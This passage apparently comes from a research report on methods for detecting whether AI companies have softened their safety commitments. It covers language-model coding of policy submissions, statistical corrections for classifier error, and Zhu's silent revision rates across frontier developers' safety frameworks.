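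Performance varies greatly with the task. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of text-analysis methods for climate claims, reports F-scores of about 90% on one stance dataset and between 31% and 57.3% on another. The F-score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% give an F-score of 67%.

The second approach uses an entailment model, which predicts whether a passage implies a proposition, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train these models on general sentence pairs, so analysts can use one without labelling policy texts for training, but they still need labelled passages to measure its errors.

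This approach can misclassify conditional support. Anthropic's sentence doesn't imply that developers should be required to test, because the requirement depends on evidence. A strictly logical model would output "neither", which an analyst might record as no position. A model that relied on shared words might output "implies", which the analyst would record as unconditional support. Analysts can also test a second proposition that includes the condition. If a passage implies the conditional version but not the plain one, it may express conditional support. Small changes in a proposition's wording can also change the output, so it helps to try several versions.

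The third approach is to prompt a language model with the codebook and the passage and ask it for a code. This requires little or no training data and can handle detailed rules about hedges and scope. But the model may fill gaps in the passage with what it learned elsewhere about the company. For example, it might code OpenAI's passage as explicit opposition to mandatory testing because critics described it that way. An analyst can check for this by replacing the company's name with "the company" and seeing whether the codes change.

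Conway and colleagues split the task into a sequence of prompts. They started with 74,222 articles and press releases and had 51,978 left after removing repeated coverage of the same story. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether an article reported a corporate stance. In the second prompt, they had the model check that the company and the issue were central to the article and record whether the stance was liberal or conservative. In the third, they asked about the company's reasons.

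People read 200 of the resulting stances and found that seven (3.5%) were not stances. With that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Comparisons with other sources suggested that the method missed less than 10% of stances. These are good results, but they measure whether the model found real stances, not whether it got their direction right. Separating support from conditional support is also a finer distinction than separating liberal from conservative, so an analyst of AI policy shouldn't assume similar accuracy.

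### The parallel in climate policy

Researchers have gone furthest with this kind of classification in corporate climate policy. LobbyMap, a platform run by the think tank InfluenceMap, publishes analysts' assessments of companies' positions, each with an excerpt from a source document. Morio and Manning (2023), in *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, turned these assessments into a dataset of 10,604 documents.

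For each document, a program must identify which of 13 policy subjects the company addresses, the company's stance on each, and the pages containing the evidence. Stance has five levels, from "strongly supporting" (+2) to "opposing" (−2), with "no position or mixed position" in the middle. Morio and Manning trained the programs on documents dated before 2022 and tested them on later ones. This design is sensible for studying change because it tests how well a classifier handles documents written after its training data.

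These are F-scores for stance, in percent:

| Method | Right stance somewhere in the document | Right stance, with credit for overlapping pages | Right stance and exact pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 36.8 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Simple model using word frequencies | 50.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |
| Longformer-large, the best language model tested | 57.3 | 44.1 | 31.5 |

The best model was clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. Even these modest scores overstate how well the programs would work in a study of softening, because none of the scores depends on matching the stance to the right subject. A program could report support for renewable energy when the company actually supported emissions rules, and still get credit for "supporting".

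A frequent error was predicting "supporting" when the analysts had chosen "no position or mixed position". In AI policy, a classifier that made the same error would label general praise for testing as support for a testing law. It could therefore miss companies replacing specific requests with vague praise. The best model also had more trouble finding the exact evidence pages in longer documents, because it read each page separately. That would be a problem for policy submissions, where a condition may be several pages away from the request it qualifies.

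The dataset's design transfers well to AI companies. An analyst can record a proposition, a stance and the page with the evidence, so anyone can check the label. LobbyMap's analysts also write short comments explaining their decisions, such as "Supports forestry sequestration for carbon offsetting but is unclear if supports regulations." A similar comment would be just as useful for a company that praises testing without mentioning a law.

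The practice of judging companies' positions on specific climate policies also transfers to AI. InfluenceMap's template for companies' climate disclosures (2023) cites a standard under which companies should assess their engagement with particular policies instead of their "top-line positions". Coders would likewise classify OpenAI's position on preemption or required testing rather than its general support for safe AI.

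The labels don't transfer, since a program trained on renewable energy has no training on frontier-model testing. The scale also needs changes, because it combines "no position" with "mixed position" and has no code for conditional support. InfluenceMap's *Climate Policy Engagement and CA100+ Target Companies* measures companies against policies consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. AI policy has no comparable agreed target, so an analyst can report whether a company supports a testing law but can't score that position against a shared standard.

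Morio and Manning also had more documents, with 7,425 for training, and some combinations of subject and stance were still rare. A handful of AI companies won't produce enough submissions and testimony to train a similar classifier. Two trained readers can code every relevant passage in a few dozen documents, and their labels can later be used to test a language model on a larger collection.

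## Coding submissions with language models

Hand coding is impractical for a collection as large as the 10,068 responses to the White House's 2025 request. At ten minutes per response, each reader would need about 42 working weeks. A language model can apply the same codebook to all of them. The analyst must then check how often the model's codes are wrong, and whether the errors could hide a change in companies' language or make one appear where there was none.

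### The procedure in order

The analyst first writes a codebook that defines codes for stance and obligation strength, sets rules for hedges and conditions, and gives examples of difficult cases. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, advise researchers to treat a language model like a second-year undergraduate assistant by giving it a rubric, worked examples and small tasks, requiring it to cite the text behind each answer, and having it pass difficult cases to a person. For a policy submission, one prompt could extract the passages about testing, another could ask who would have to act, and a third could ask for the stance. Separate prompts let the analyst see which step failed when a final code is wrong.

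Next, two people independently label a random sample of passages. The analyst draws the sample separately from each year, so that both years have enough passages, and records each passage's chance of selection.

Human coders shouldn't see the model's codes. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, asked an annotator to label 40 public comments and then showed the annotator the labels that four language models had given. The annotator changed 21 of the 40, in 12 cases to a reading that a model had suggested. The changes may have improved the labels, but labels revised this way are no longer an independent check on the models.

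The analyst uses part of the labelled sample to write the prompt and keeps the rest for a single test. Anyone who tries ten prompts and reports the best score on the same passages will overstate the model's accuracy, because that score is probably due in part to chance.

Before coding the full corpus, the analyst freezes the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. Providers update and retire hosted models, so the same prompt may give different codes a year later. If the analyst codes old documents with one version and new documents with another, a difference in the codes could come from either the companies' language or the model.

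The model then codes every passage and copies the exact words that support each code. A program can confirm that those words occur in the document, which catches invented quotations but not misreadings. For example, a model could quote Anthropic's sentence on required testing accurately and still miss the condition attached to the requirement.

Finally, the analyst uses the held-out hand labels to correct the totals for the model's errors.

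### Six worldviews in 10,068 comments

The largest study to code AI policy submissions with a language model is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which covers all 10,068 responses. Its purpose was to map what different groups asked for, not to detect softening. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and had a model label every response with an institution type, a primary "worldview" and a secondary one. The six worldviews were accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. Carvão also led the later study that scored policies with embeddings.

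Carvão and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on the institution type in about 99% of cases and on the worldview in about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined the prompt and ran the model on all the submissions. They discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", a category that included individuals.

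The 99% agreement between the two models is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt named the sixteen Big Tech companies and 97% of the retained responses belonged to Civil Society. If both models used the three types in about those proportions, they would agree on about 95% of responses by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.81, which is still good.

The 85% figure is harder to interpret because the study doesn't state whether the models had to match on one worldview or both. The researchers also describe refining the prompt after the comparison, so the figure may not apply to the final prompt.

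Agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are accurate. Suppose two models each give one label per comment and agree on 85% of comments. At least one model is wrong about each of the other 15%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 92.5%. It could be much lower, because both could be wrong about every comment on which they agree. If a rule in the prompt is faulty, for example, two models that follow it will make the same errors.

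The researchers report little human validation of the model's codes. They manually corrected "a few misclassifications" and describe two. The model had assigned a nonprofit made up of technology companies to Big Tech, along with a Microsoft engineer who was writing in a personal capacity. Both errors concerned institution type and broke explicit rules in the prompt. Without these corrections, the Big Tech group would have had 18 members, two of them misclassified. The description of the methods gives no accuracy figure for worldviews against hand labels, although the researchers could have calculated one from the 45 submissions they read.

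*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 42.3 million comments on US regulations, labelled by language models. People checked 50 labels at each of eleven steps and found 95% correct overall. Separate blind checks gave lower figures. People agreed with the model on 87% of 52 pairs of claims, and confirmed 80% of 70 decisions about whether an agency had adopted a commenter's wording. An average across many steps can therefore hide a weak step. Fifty labels is also a small sample for judging one step. If 48 are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 86% to nearly 100%.

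### How the prompt can turn framing into a label

Carvão and colleagues printed their full prompt, which makes it possible to see how a company's choice of words could affect its label. The prompt lists "AI safety" as a typical phrase of safety advocates. It also has a rule that comments emphasizing American leadership in international competition belong under "National Security Hawk", including those that refer to a global AI race. Compare two constructed requests:

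- A: Congress should require AI safety tests before release to prevent catastrophic accidents.
- B: Congress should require tests before release so that America can win the global AI race without arming its adversaries.

A and B both support a legal requirement to test, but the prompt steers the model toward "Safety Advocate" for A and "National Security Hawk" for B. If a company moved from A to B, it would seem to have stopped advocating safety even though its stance on testing hadn't changed. The prompt also lists the word "containment" as typical of both worldviews.

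The prompt instructs the model to infer the writer's priorities and not to rely solely on key phrases. Allowing a second label also helps, since a comment can be coded as both a safety advocate's and a national security hawk's. The researchers placed Anthropic in both groups when they read the submissions themselves. But a submission that discussed safety, national security and deregulation could plausibly fit three labels, and the model can assign only two.

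An analyst could measure how much the labels depend on phrases listed in the prompt by taking 50 comments, replacing phrases such as "AI safety" with unlisted equivalents, and counting how many labels change. A better design would ask separate questions about salience, framing and stance, so that the label for a new frame could not replace the label for an unchanged stance.

The study's worldview labels would be a weak baseline for measuring softening. The Big Tech group has only 16 responses, so changing one company's primary label moves the group's percentages by about 6 points. The group also includes Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin, whose submissions are little evidence of how developers of frontier models write about safety.

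### A false decline and how to correct it

Falling recall can make safety language seem to decline when it hasn't. To correct for this, the analyst also needs to know the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 30% of passages in company documents are about safety in each of two years, and a model codes each passage as about safety or not. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of other passages that the model correctly leaves unflagged. The share that the model reports is:

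measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term counts the safety passages that the model finds, and the second counts its false positives. Specificity is 0.95 in both years. Sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.50 because companies adopt new safety vocabulary that the model misses.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% |
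| Safety passages found | 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.150 |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 |
| Measured share | 29% | 18.5% |

The measured share falls by more than a third, although companies wrote about safety exactly as much as before. Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

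For the first year this is (0.29 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.24/0.80 = 0.30. For the second it is (0.185 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.135/0.45 = 0.30, so the decline disappears after correction. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

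The correction requires separate error rates for each year. Using the first year's sensitivity for both would give a second-year share of 0.135/0.80, or 16.9%. The apparent fall would be 13.1 points, larger than the 10.5 points before any correction. Averaging the two sensitivities is worse, giving shares of 38.4% and 21.6%, a fall of 16.8 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in comparisons between two AI models. On a set of biology questions, correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends calculating the denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, separately for each group. A small value makes the corrected estimate unstable, and groups with different values shouldn't share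 a correction.

The error rates also have to come from a suitable sample. If people check only the passages the model flagged, they will find its false alarms but never the safety passages it missed. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), error rates from a set of easy or conveniently available passages can also make the correction wrong when some kinds of content are harder to label than others.

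Even a random sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose two people label 200 random passages from the second year and find 60 about safety, and the model had flagged 30 of those 60. The estimated sensitivity is 0.50, with a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.63. With those limits, the correction gives a true share between 23% and 42%, before allowing for uncertainty in the specificity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include all these sources of uncertainty. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time varying the two error rates within their sampling error and recalculating the corrected share. They still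 had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. This kind of assumption fails when companies change their vocabulary.

Rare categories are even harder. If only 1% of passages express conditional support for a law, a model with sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.95 would flag 5.8% of passages, and about six in seven of those would be false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that at a true rate near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It is safer for people to read every passage that might belong to a rare category.

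### Design-based supervised learning

In the example with 200 labelled passages, the analyst could simply ignore the model. The hand labels put the share at 30%, with an interval from about 24% to 36% if the corpus has 2,000 passages. That is narrower than the interval from the correction formula. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combines the hand labels with the model's codes for the rest of the corpus. It gives each passage an adjusted value:

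adjusted value = prediction + (*R*/π) × (hand label − prediction)

*R* is 1 if people labelled the passage and 0 if they didn't, and π is the passage's chance of being selected for labelling. In the simplest version, the prediction is the code the model assigned to the passage, 1 for safety and 0 for anything else.

With 200 of 2,000 passages selected at random, π is 0.1. The model flags 370 passages in the full corpus. In the labelled sample, it missed 30 safety passages and wrongly flagged 7 others. Each missed passage gets an adjusted value of 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, because it stands for about ten such errors in the corpus. Each wrongly flagged passage gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. All other passages keep the model's code. The adjustments add 10 for each missed passage and subtract 10 for each wrongly flagged one, so the total is 370 + 300 − 70 = 600, or 30% of the corpus.

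The analyst doesn't need to know why the model missed those passages or assume that its errors are the same in both years. In the full method, a second statistical model learns to predict the hand labels from the language model's code and other information about the document. It makes predictions only for passages it wasn't trained on. The analyst can then regress the adjusted values on year, company and genre to test whether safety passages became rarer.

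The method helps most when the language model is fairly accurate. In the first year of the example, the simple version gives a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the hand labels alone. In the second year, when the model misses half the safety passages, the margin is 5.4 points, so the model's codes add little.

Egami and colleagues simulated an analysis using uncorrected codes that were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested design-based supervised learning on real data, including 500 texts labelled for misinformation. A language model labelled 78% of these correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 hand labels, design-based supervised learning removed almost all of that bias, and its intervals contained the true share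 about 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

These guarantees hold only if every document had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for hand labeling. A sample drawn from submissions up to 2025 can't correct the codes for a submission from 2026, so the analyst has to label some of the new text. The method also treats the hand labels as correct and the documents as independent. Passages from the same submission resemble each other, so an analyst who samples passages should allow for this when calculating confidence intervals.

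### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

An analyst who skips these corrections can reach different conclusions by choosing a different model or prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published studies, including stance detection and the coding of party manifestos, using several prompts for each task. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one supported by human labels.

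GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues weighted the two situations equally and calculated an overall error rate of 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, hardly better than random labels, which were wrong 53% of the time.

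Someone seeking a particular result could easily get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. The researchers call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether intentionally or not.

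High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. In one task, labels with an F-score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A few errors can greatly affect a result if they fall mostly in one group, for example when a model misses more safety passages in one year than in another. Results near the usual threshold for statistical significance were especially unreliable, which is a concern for studies of AI companies because these studies have few documents and often produce borderline results.

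Models newer than GPT-4o and the others in that study may make fewer errors, but Najera and colleagues found that recent models still identify different main arguments in the same text. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to code 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about the foods that shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. In one condition, the models described each comment's main argument in their own words, using five versions of the prompt. In the other, they chose from a 17-category rubric developed by nutrition researchers, and each model ran ten times. Najera and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer and grouped similar answers.

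| How the four models' answers compared | Own words | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Same main argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The models were much better at identifying stance. On 150 hand-labelled comments, they distinguished support from opposition with average accuracy between 91% and 96% in both conditions. With the rubric, their accuracy on the main argument ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini, even though Mistral had scored highest on stance in the other condition. An analyst who checked only stance would have missed how poorly some models identified the main argument.

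Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric suppressed disagreement without resolving it, because many comments support several reasonable readings. That criticism is fair if an agency wants to know everything the public said. It is weaker when a researcher is testing a specific claim of softening, since a codebook is meant to exclude readings that don't bear on the claim. The results suggest that models are more dependable when asked about a stated proposition than when asked for a text's main theme, and the "worldviews" in the Harvard study are closer to themes. But the stance task was also easier than coding company submissions, because it concerned one proposed rule and had no code for conditional support or for taking no position.

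Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and tests in advance and reporting the results from every combination. They also found that using 100 hand labels and no model labels reduced false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also reduced false positives but could raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, hand labels alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences.

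This result is less favorable to design-based supervised learning than the tests by Egami and colleagues, who measured how large an estimate's errors were, not whether the estimate crossed a significance threshold. Both studies found uncorrected model codes unreliable. For a public claim that a company has softened its language, it seems reasonable to accept more missed changes in return for fewer false accusations.

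### When a company's model codes its own documents

The Harvard study used Google's Gemini to classify all the responses, including Google's. Studies of AI companies can hardly avoid this conflict of interest if they use a leading commercial model, because the companies they study make those models.

A developer could train its model to describe the company favorably, but a slant could also arise by accident. If the training data included many of the company's own posts, the model might interpret vague phrases as the company intended them and code "we deploy iteratively" as a firm safety commitment. A model trained to avoid praising the company might instead code firm commitments as vague. Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on proposed regulations and found that most of the models agreed more with government commenters than with labor unions. This shows that models can favor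 some groups' arguments, but not that they misclassify a company's text.

One test is to have each company's model code both companies' documents. The table shows invented shares of passages coded as supporting mandatory testing.

| | Company A's passages | Company B's passages |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 40% | 30% |
| Company B's model | 34% | 32% |

Company A's model finds 6 points more support in A's passages than B's model does, but 2 points less in B's passages. If A's model were more likely to label any passage as supportive, it would find more support in both sets. The 8-point difference suggests that at least one model treats its developer's documents differently. It doesn't show which one, or whether the cause is favoritism or familiarity with the developer's vocabulary. Blind human labels for the same passages would show which model is making the errors. With real data,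 the analyst would also need an uncertainty interval for the difference, because an 8-point difference could occur by chance in a few dozen passages.

A second test adapts the earlier check of changing the company's name. The analyst gives the model the same 100 passages twice, attributed once to its own developer and once to a rival. Suppose 14 codes change, and 12 of those are more favorable under the developer's name. If the name had no systematic effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This test can miss a slant that depends on a company's writing style or on documents in the model's training data, so it can't replace the comparison with human labels.

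If either test finds a slant, the analyst can use a model from a developer outside the study or have people code the passages that determine the result. The analyst still needs to check every model against hand labels, because a model from an outside developer can also misread conditions.

### Coding spoken testimony

Testimony is harder to code than a written submission because several people produce the text. The analyst first has to separate the speakers, or a senator's uses of "safety" will count toward the witness's total. The witness's prepared statement should also be coded separately from the answers, because the company chose only the statement's topics.

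An answer often makes sense only with its question. If a senator asks whether Congress should require safety tests and the witness replies "Yes", the answer supports a mandate but contains no safety words. The model should therefore be given the question and answer together but code only the witness's position. It should also quote both as evidence, because the proposal appears only in the senator's question.

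The codebook should distinguish positions that witnesses volunteer from those they give when asked. Suppose a chief executive endorses mandatory testing in one hearing when asked about it directly, and doesn't mention it in the next, where nobody asks. The silence is weak evidence that the executive's position has changed. A fairer comparison would use answers to similar questions in both hearings, or only the prepared statements.

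Interruptions can remove the most important part of an answer. A witness cut off after "We would support that, provided" has signaled a condition without stating it. The coder should mark the answer as incomplete and look for the rest later in the transcript or in written answers submitted after the hearing. The hand-labelled sample should include interrupted answers to check whether the model fills the gaps from outside knowledge. The analyst should also calculate error rates for testimony separately, since a prompt that works on polished submissions may do much worse on speech.

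## Comparing successive versions of a document

An analyst who codes two versions of a safety framework separately might find 40 firm commitments in the old one and 35 in the new. Those totals could mean the company dropped five commitments, or dropped twenty and made fifteen new ones. To find out which commitments changed, the analyst has to line up the two versions and compare them.

Comparison usually starts with a diff, in which a program looks for the longest series of lines or words that both texts contain in the same order. The program marks everything else in the old text as deleted and everything else in the new text as added. If a company changes "will" to "may" in a promise to pause training, a word-level diff marks both words, even though the edit barely changes the text's embedding.

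### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit has had to describe its mission in its tax return every year, and the US tax authority can use the description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and loaded them into git, a program for tracking changes to files. Comparing each version with the one before it shows five revisions.

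| Tax years | Wording about safety | Other changes from the previous text |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Drops the wish to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Same | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence" |
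| 2022–2023 | Same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | |
| 2024 | None | Shrinks from 63 words to 13 and drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

OpenAI's 2021 edit changed its stated role from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself. A count of "safe" would miss this change because the word appears once in each version.

The 2024 edit attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had removed the word "safely", which "was found in every IRS filing previously". However, the texts at the end of the article show that "safely" first appeared in 2022 and was gone two years later. Every earlier filing did contain the phrase "safe AI technology", so OpenAI did remove all mention of safety, but the word "safely" did not date from its founding. The headline's count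 is also one too high, since six different texts make five changes.

Fortune's list could mislead a program too. It includes each year's deleted and inserted words in the same text, so a plain-text copy of the 2024 entry still contains both "safely" and "safe".

Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the deletion, took it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. According to Gioino, OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission to serve the same goal and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. OpenAI had also used the new wording before. It matches the version that Krueger, the former employee, treated as the familiar one in March 2025, eight months before the filing came out. The diff shows when the wording changed in the tax return, but OpenAI may have changed how it described itself elsewhere much earlier.

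The new text no longer mentions safety. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI loosened a commitment, because the old text stated a goal without requiring anything specific. Ebrahim lists firmer provisions in the company's October 2025 restructuring agreement. One gives a committee of the nonprofit's board powers that could include halting a release. Another requires the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, not finances, on safety and security issues. He objects that a mission that doesn't mention safety makes it hard to hold either board to account. His concern is reasonable, but testing it requires reading the agreement alongside the tax returns.

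### When paragraphs move

Diffs work well on OpenAI's mission statement because it is short and mostly keeps its order. Safety frameworks run to dozens of pages, and companies often reorganize them. Suppose a framework contains these constructed clauses:

- We will test every model before release.
- We will publish the results.
- The board reviews exceptions.

The company then rewrites it:

- The board reviews exceptions.
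- Every model undergoes testing before release.
- We may publish a summary of the results.

A line-by-line diff matches only the sentence about the board, so the company seems to have dropped two promises and made two new ones. A word-level diff also matches short phrases such as "before release", which helps little. A person can see that the company still promises to test, in different words. The promise to publish is weaker in two ways: "will" is now "may", and it now covers a summary instead of the results.

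The solution is to match commitments by subject, regardless of where they appear or how the company words them. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) did this for the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its corpus has 43 framework files and 9 companion documents, such as compliance policies, that might contain commitments moved out of a framework. Seven of the companies had issued more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 of these pairs.

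For each pair of versions, the coder lists every commitment in the old version and looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject. The coder then marks each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Finally, the coder searches the new version for commitments with no predecessor and codes them as added. If an edit strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu's rule is to code it as weakened and flag it as mixed.

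A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. Most of the examples here are real edits from the corpus.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta deleted "match or" from a description of the models its framework covers, leaving those that exceed existing ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Anthropic dropped the rule that a fourfold rise in a measure of training effort triggers a new assessment |
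| Actor | xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
| Obligation strength | Google DeepMind's safety cases "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure scope | "We will publish the results" becomes "We will publish a summary" (constructed) |
| Consequence | Meta's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

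Present-tense descriptions such as "we test every model" count as firm commitments. Deleting an item from a list is a material change if the list follows "including", because those items define the commitment's scope, but not if it follows "for example", because those items only illustrate it.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about each material change. The account may be a changelog, an announcement post or a redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every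 six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", but readers wouldn't learn from this that the discussions became less frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't point to it.

Partly announced changes could count either way, so Zhu calculates two rates:

strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

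The largest single revision in the corpus is Anthropic's replacement of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, with version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened 4 and left 9 materially unchanged. It also added 26 commitments, making 86 material changes in total. Of these, 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is (27 + 31)/86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which counts only the fully silent changes, is 27/86, or 0.31.

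Anthropic was open about the most important change, and its announcement explained at length why it was giving up commitments that bound it alone. In version 2.2, it promised to pause training of sufficiently capable models until it had a specified security standard in place. In version 3.0, it promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has "a significant lead". The verb is still "will", but the promise now depends on Anthropic's judgment about its rivals.

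Anthropic had loosened its language about pausing before. Version 1.0, from 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. According to Zhu, a 2024 promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" replaced this commitment. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's changelog. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training, so a search for the word "pause" would not have revealed the earlier weakening.

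Some other changes in version 3.0 were much harder to find. In its post, Anthropic gave the schedule for its new risk reports but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, so Zhu codes that change as partly announced. Anthropic also stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and didn't mention this in the post.

The company's detailed plans for security audits disappeared from the policy as well. Zhu found a vaguer version in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate Anthropic document, and coded the commitment as relocated. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the framework as Anthropic's response to California's AI safety law, SB 53, and argues that it is legally binding but lacks the detail of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment moved from the policy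 to the framework could therefore become legally binding but less detailed. Zhu could compare the policy only with the framework's July 2026 edition because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones, so the wording in force in February may have been different.

Coding whether a company announced a change also requires judgment. Version 3.0 omits Version 2.2's promise to delete model weights, the files that make up a trained model, in some circumstances. Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced, then changed this to announced because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing a whole class of demanding commitments. But someone who read only the post would probably not guess that deleting weights was among them.

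### Results across companies

Eight of the traced revisions came with an account from the company. "Loosened" here covers commitments that the company weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
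| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Together these revisions contain 392 material changes. The strict rate is 252/392, or 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30% (95% interval 26% to 35%). The strict rate is higher because it includes the 134 changes that companies described only in general terms.

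Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. An unannounced change to a paragraph counts three times if the coder has split that paragraph into three commitments. When Zhu grouped changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The totals also leave out the best and worst cases of disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contain 88 material changes, so Zhu gives it no rate. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 340/480, or 71%, and the lenient rate to 206/480, or 43%. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions. A redline marks every edit, so Zhu assigns those five a rate of zero. Zhu counts seven Anthropic revisions in the text, but the list of versions shows eight.

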